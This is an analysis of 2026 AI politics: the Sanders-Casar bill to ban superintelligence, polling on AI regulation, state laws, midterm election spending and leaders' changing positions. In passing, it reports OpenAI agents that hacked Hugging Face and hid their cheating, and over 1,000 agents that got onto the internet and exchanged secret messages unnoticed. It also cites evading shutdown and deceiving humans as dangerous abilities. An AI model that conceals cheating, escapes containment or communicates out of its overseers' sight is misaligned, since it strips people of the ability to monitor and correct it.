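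- Development of other advanced AI stops until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.
- The department monitors the most advanced systems at every stage. It supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.
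- People who break the law face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face the "corporate death penalty", a term for dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.
- The United States seeks international agreements against superintelligence and uses tools such as export controls to prevent other countries from building it.

The bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent unless Congress repealed it, unlike the prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Its pause on other advanced AI would last only until the government set up a cabinet department and wrote mandatory safety standards. People who want only standards would get them after that delay.

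The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify their own functions. This clause has received less notice than the definition of superintelligence but could matter as much. Some existing models may qualify, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, but how much AI stays legal would depend on what regulators count as deception.

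The sponsors mainly cite recent accidents to justify the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, recounts how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. That is a good argument for the pause but a weaker one for the permanent ban, since the companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards.

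Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

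Leading Democrats have been cautious too. In August, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that the party's likely presidential candidates were avoiding the question, although some strategists feared this would leave the party unprepared in 2028. When the bill came out, Sanders said candidates have "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

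The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. The same is true of the data center moratorium that Sanders introduced in March, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee.

### What the 68% poll measured

In the week after the announcement, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% agreed with the Sanders-Casar proposal. According to Common Dreams, the proposal would pause AI development "until guardrails are set up" and ban superintelligence completely.

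The 68% is support for the two measures together, so a voter who mainly wants guardrails could agree because of the first, without a firm view on a permanent ban. The result is close to the 67% who favored a temporary pause in Verasight's 2025 poll, so adding a ban on superintelligence doesn't seem to have reduced support much.

The poll is good evidence that a candidate could support the bill without alienating most voters, but much weaker evidence that the bill is their first choice. When the AI Policy Institute offered both standards and a ban, about two-thirds chose standards. The new department may be one of the bill's more popular parts, because the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favored a federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety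 test.

### State laws and bans on particular uses

The main state laws on advanced AI regulate it instead of banning it. In 2025 California and New York passed laws that make developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's 2026 pause on data center permits comes closer to a ban, but it restricts construction rather than models. A state ban on advanced AI might achieve little, because companies could train their models elsewhere. California might have more influence than other states, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there.

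Lawmakers have been more willing to ban particular uses of AI. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and Illinois banned AI therapy. More such bills are pending. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the AI Fraud Accountability Act, from two Republicans, which would prohibit using AI to impersonate real or imaginary people.

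Bans like these are very popular. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 78% of voters wanted to ban deceptive AI content targeting federal candidates on social media, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Milder rules are just as popular. The University of Maryland survey found that 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted labels on all publicly shared deepfakes.

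Bans on harmful uses of AI protect obvious victims and place little burden on most AI companies, so they would probably have passed even if nobody had wanted to stop AI development. They are therefore weak evidence that the demand for a broader ban has influenced lawmakers.

The defeat of a federal moratorium on state AI laws is a better test of public influence. The moratorium would have halted regulation of AI, not its development. In the summer of 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise version, but Blackburn abandoned it less than a day later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

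Nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed the moratorium in a May 2025 poll that Public Citizen cites. Public opinion probably made it easier to defeat, but many governors and state attorneys general also opposed it because it would have taken away their states' powers. By November, supporters were trying to add a similar measure to a defense bill, although voters opposed the new measure by 57% to 19%.

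### How much do voters care about AI?

Politicians can safely ignore a majority that cares more about other issues. Political scientists call an issue's importance relative to others its salience, and the evidence on AI's salience seems contradictory. AI came last among 13 issues in the September survey that Gold reported. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to influence AI politics, reports that 56% of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote.

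The question format explains much of the difference, as it does in polls about people's fears, because a voter can call several issues major factors but rank only one first. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so it counted people who were mostly thinking of their electricity bills. And a voter may call AI a major factor but still support the same party as always. Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

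AI may well become a more important political issue. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 74% of voters expected this. But people often expect an issue to grow in importance without planning to change their own vote over it.

Voters who do care about AI mostly care about its immediate effects, according to a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by the center-left think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO (Whittaker 2026, *Proceed with Caution*). Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, yet slightly more were optimistic about its future development (44%) than pessimistic (41%).

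A candidate who wants these people's votes has more reason to promise lower electricity bills than an end to AI development. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in 2026, but they focused on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. They took 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's count, with a few races undecided. Most analysts think AI had little effect on the result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call this an "uncontroversial early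 verdict".

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI a larger role, attributing the Democrats' victories at least partly to growing anxiety about it. Both accounts can be right if AI added to a general dissatisfaction with the government. But voters were also angry about high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, according to Casey Newton, a columnist cited in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Those issues alone could have produced a large Democratic victory.

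The AI industry gained little from its election spending. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates, put $72.3 million into AI-related campaigning. Gage reports that $27.9 million of this came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation.

| Group | Main funders | Aim | Result in the general election |
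|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides state rules | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a political liability | All their targets lost |

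None of these aims is a ban, and the largest donor in favor of more regulation is an AI company. The election was therefore partly a contest between companies over what the rules should be.

It is also hard to tell whether the money changed any results. Gage credits the two groups in the last row with 11 successes out of 11, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten different targets. Most of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates of both parties for the same reason. The Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI.

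The spending could still affect policy if politicians believe it mattered. Transformer reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million by the first primaries. A member of Congress might reasonably have feared becoming its target. Hashim expects members to fear it less now that it has lost.

Voters influenced policy most directly where they could vote on data centers. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, and almost half of the measures were in Ohio. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers, though the national swing to the Democrats must have helped her. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

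### Why have leaders changed their positions?

Leaders of AI companies and governments now talk about slowing or controlling AI far more than they did at the start of 2026. Public opinion may be one reason, but frightening incidents and the companies' own interests could also explain the change.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026, asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it. Events explain this letter better than opinion polls do. The signatories see the technology up close, and the public learned of the OpenAI breach that same month. Self-interest is an unlikely motive, since many of them own shares in their companies and could lose money from a slowdown, although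 they risk much less by asking for the means to slow AI than by asking for an immediate halt.

Before these incidents, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was already willing to slow down. In February he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

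Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* opposes a general pause. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would be a slowdown with mandatory standards, close to what most voters choose in polls.

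Company interests clearly play a part. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, whereas a law would slow them all. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Anthropic could benefit if smaller competitors found the requirements harder to meet. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. The incidents probably made the proposal more urgent, and public support made politicians more likely to listen.

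President Trump's position has changed more in tone than in substance. On September 14 he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The next week, at the United Nations, he again rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and called its development a race that America was winning, Roll Call reports. On October 4 he announced a federal task force on AI. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

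The October task force came a month before the election, so the result can't explain it, although fear of losing might. Republican opinion doesn't convincingly explain the timing either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 58% of Republicans in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 53% in February and March. The rise is small enough to be chance, and most Republicans already held this view well before Trump used the word "hoax". The surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, which WilmerHale expects Congress to investigate, fits the timing better. Trump was also preparing for talks with China, and it is hard for a government to seek an agreement on AI while calling the danger a hoax.

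British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. He warned in a statement from his office that the world could be near a point where AI improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

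Burnham's call also falls short of a ban and so far has no legal force. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, though a parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September. Public worry may have encouraged the call, since tens of thousands of people had joined PauseAI UK that autumn. Britain also has a practical reason to work with other countries first. Its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and most of DeepMind's main rivals are American or Chinese, so a British law alone would do little to control them.

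### Are voters getting standards or being ignored?

One view is that Congress and the companies are responding to the demand for a ban with the standards that most voters prefer. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. It would be stronger than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which Transformer's earlier article *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised but expected to struggle. Hashim even thinks data center moratoria might be possible, but does not mention a ban on superintelligence.

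On this view, calls for a ban can help even if a ban never passes. A company that fears the Sanders-Casar bill may accept compulsory testing as the lesser evil, and a moderate politician can present testing as a compromise. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, but Hashim says AI companies have begun to tone down their opposition to regulation and expects this to continue as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

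Voluntary guidelines like those in the Stop Rogue AI Act would not satisfy most voters. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

Others argue that politicians are ignoring the public. Public Citizen argues that voters have wanted strict rules for years and that lawmakers who side with the industry are out of step with them. Cappelletti wrote in September that Congress had "so far done little" to restrain AI companies, and the election has not yet changed any federal law. Newton cites social media as a warning. After 2016, Congress spent years debating how to regulate it and never passed meaningful rules, which left the matter mostly to judges and juries.

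The new majority's first plans also focus mainly on oversight, which can lead to legislation or take its place. WilmerHale expects hearings on chip exports, military AI and how companies test their models. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

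Democrats can't pass strong standards alone. With 55 senators, they would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump could then veto the bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill after such a heavy defeat, but Trump rejected "robust regulation" two weeks after that prediction.

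The view that politicians are ignoring the public currently describes federal law better than the more hopeful view, which rests on proposals and forecasts. A binding federal law on testing in 2027 would give most voters roughly what they say they want, but it would disappoint the three in ten adults who say nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, because a company that passed the tests could still build it.
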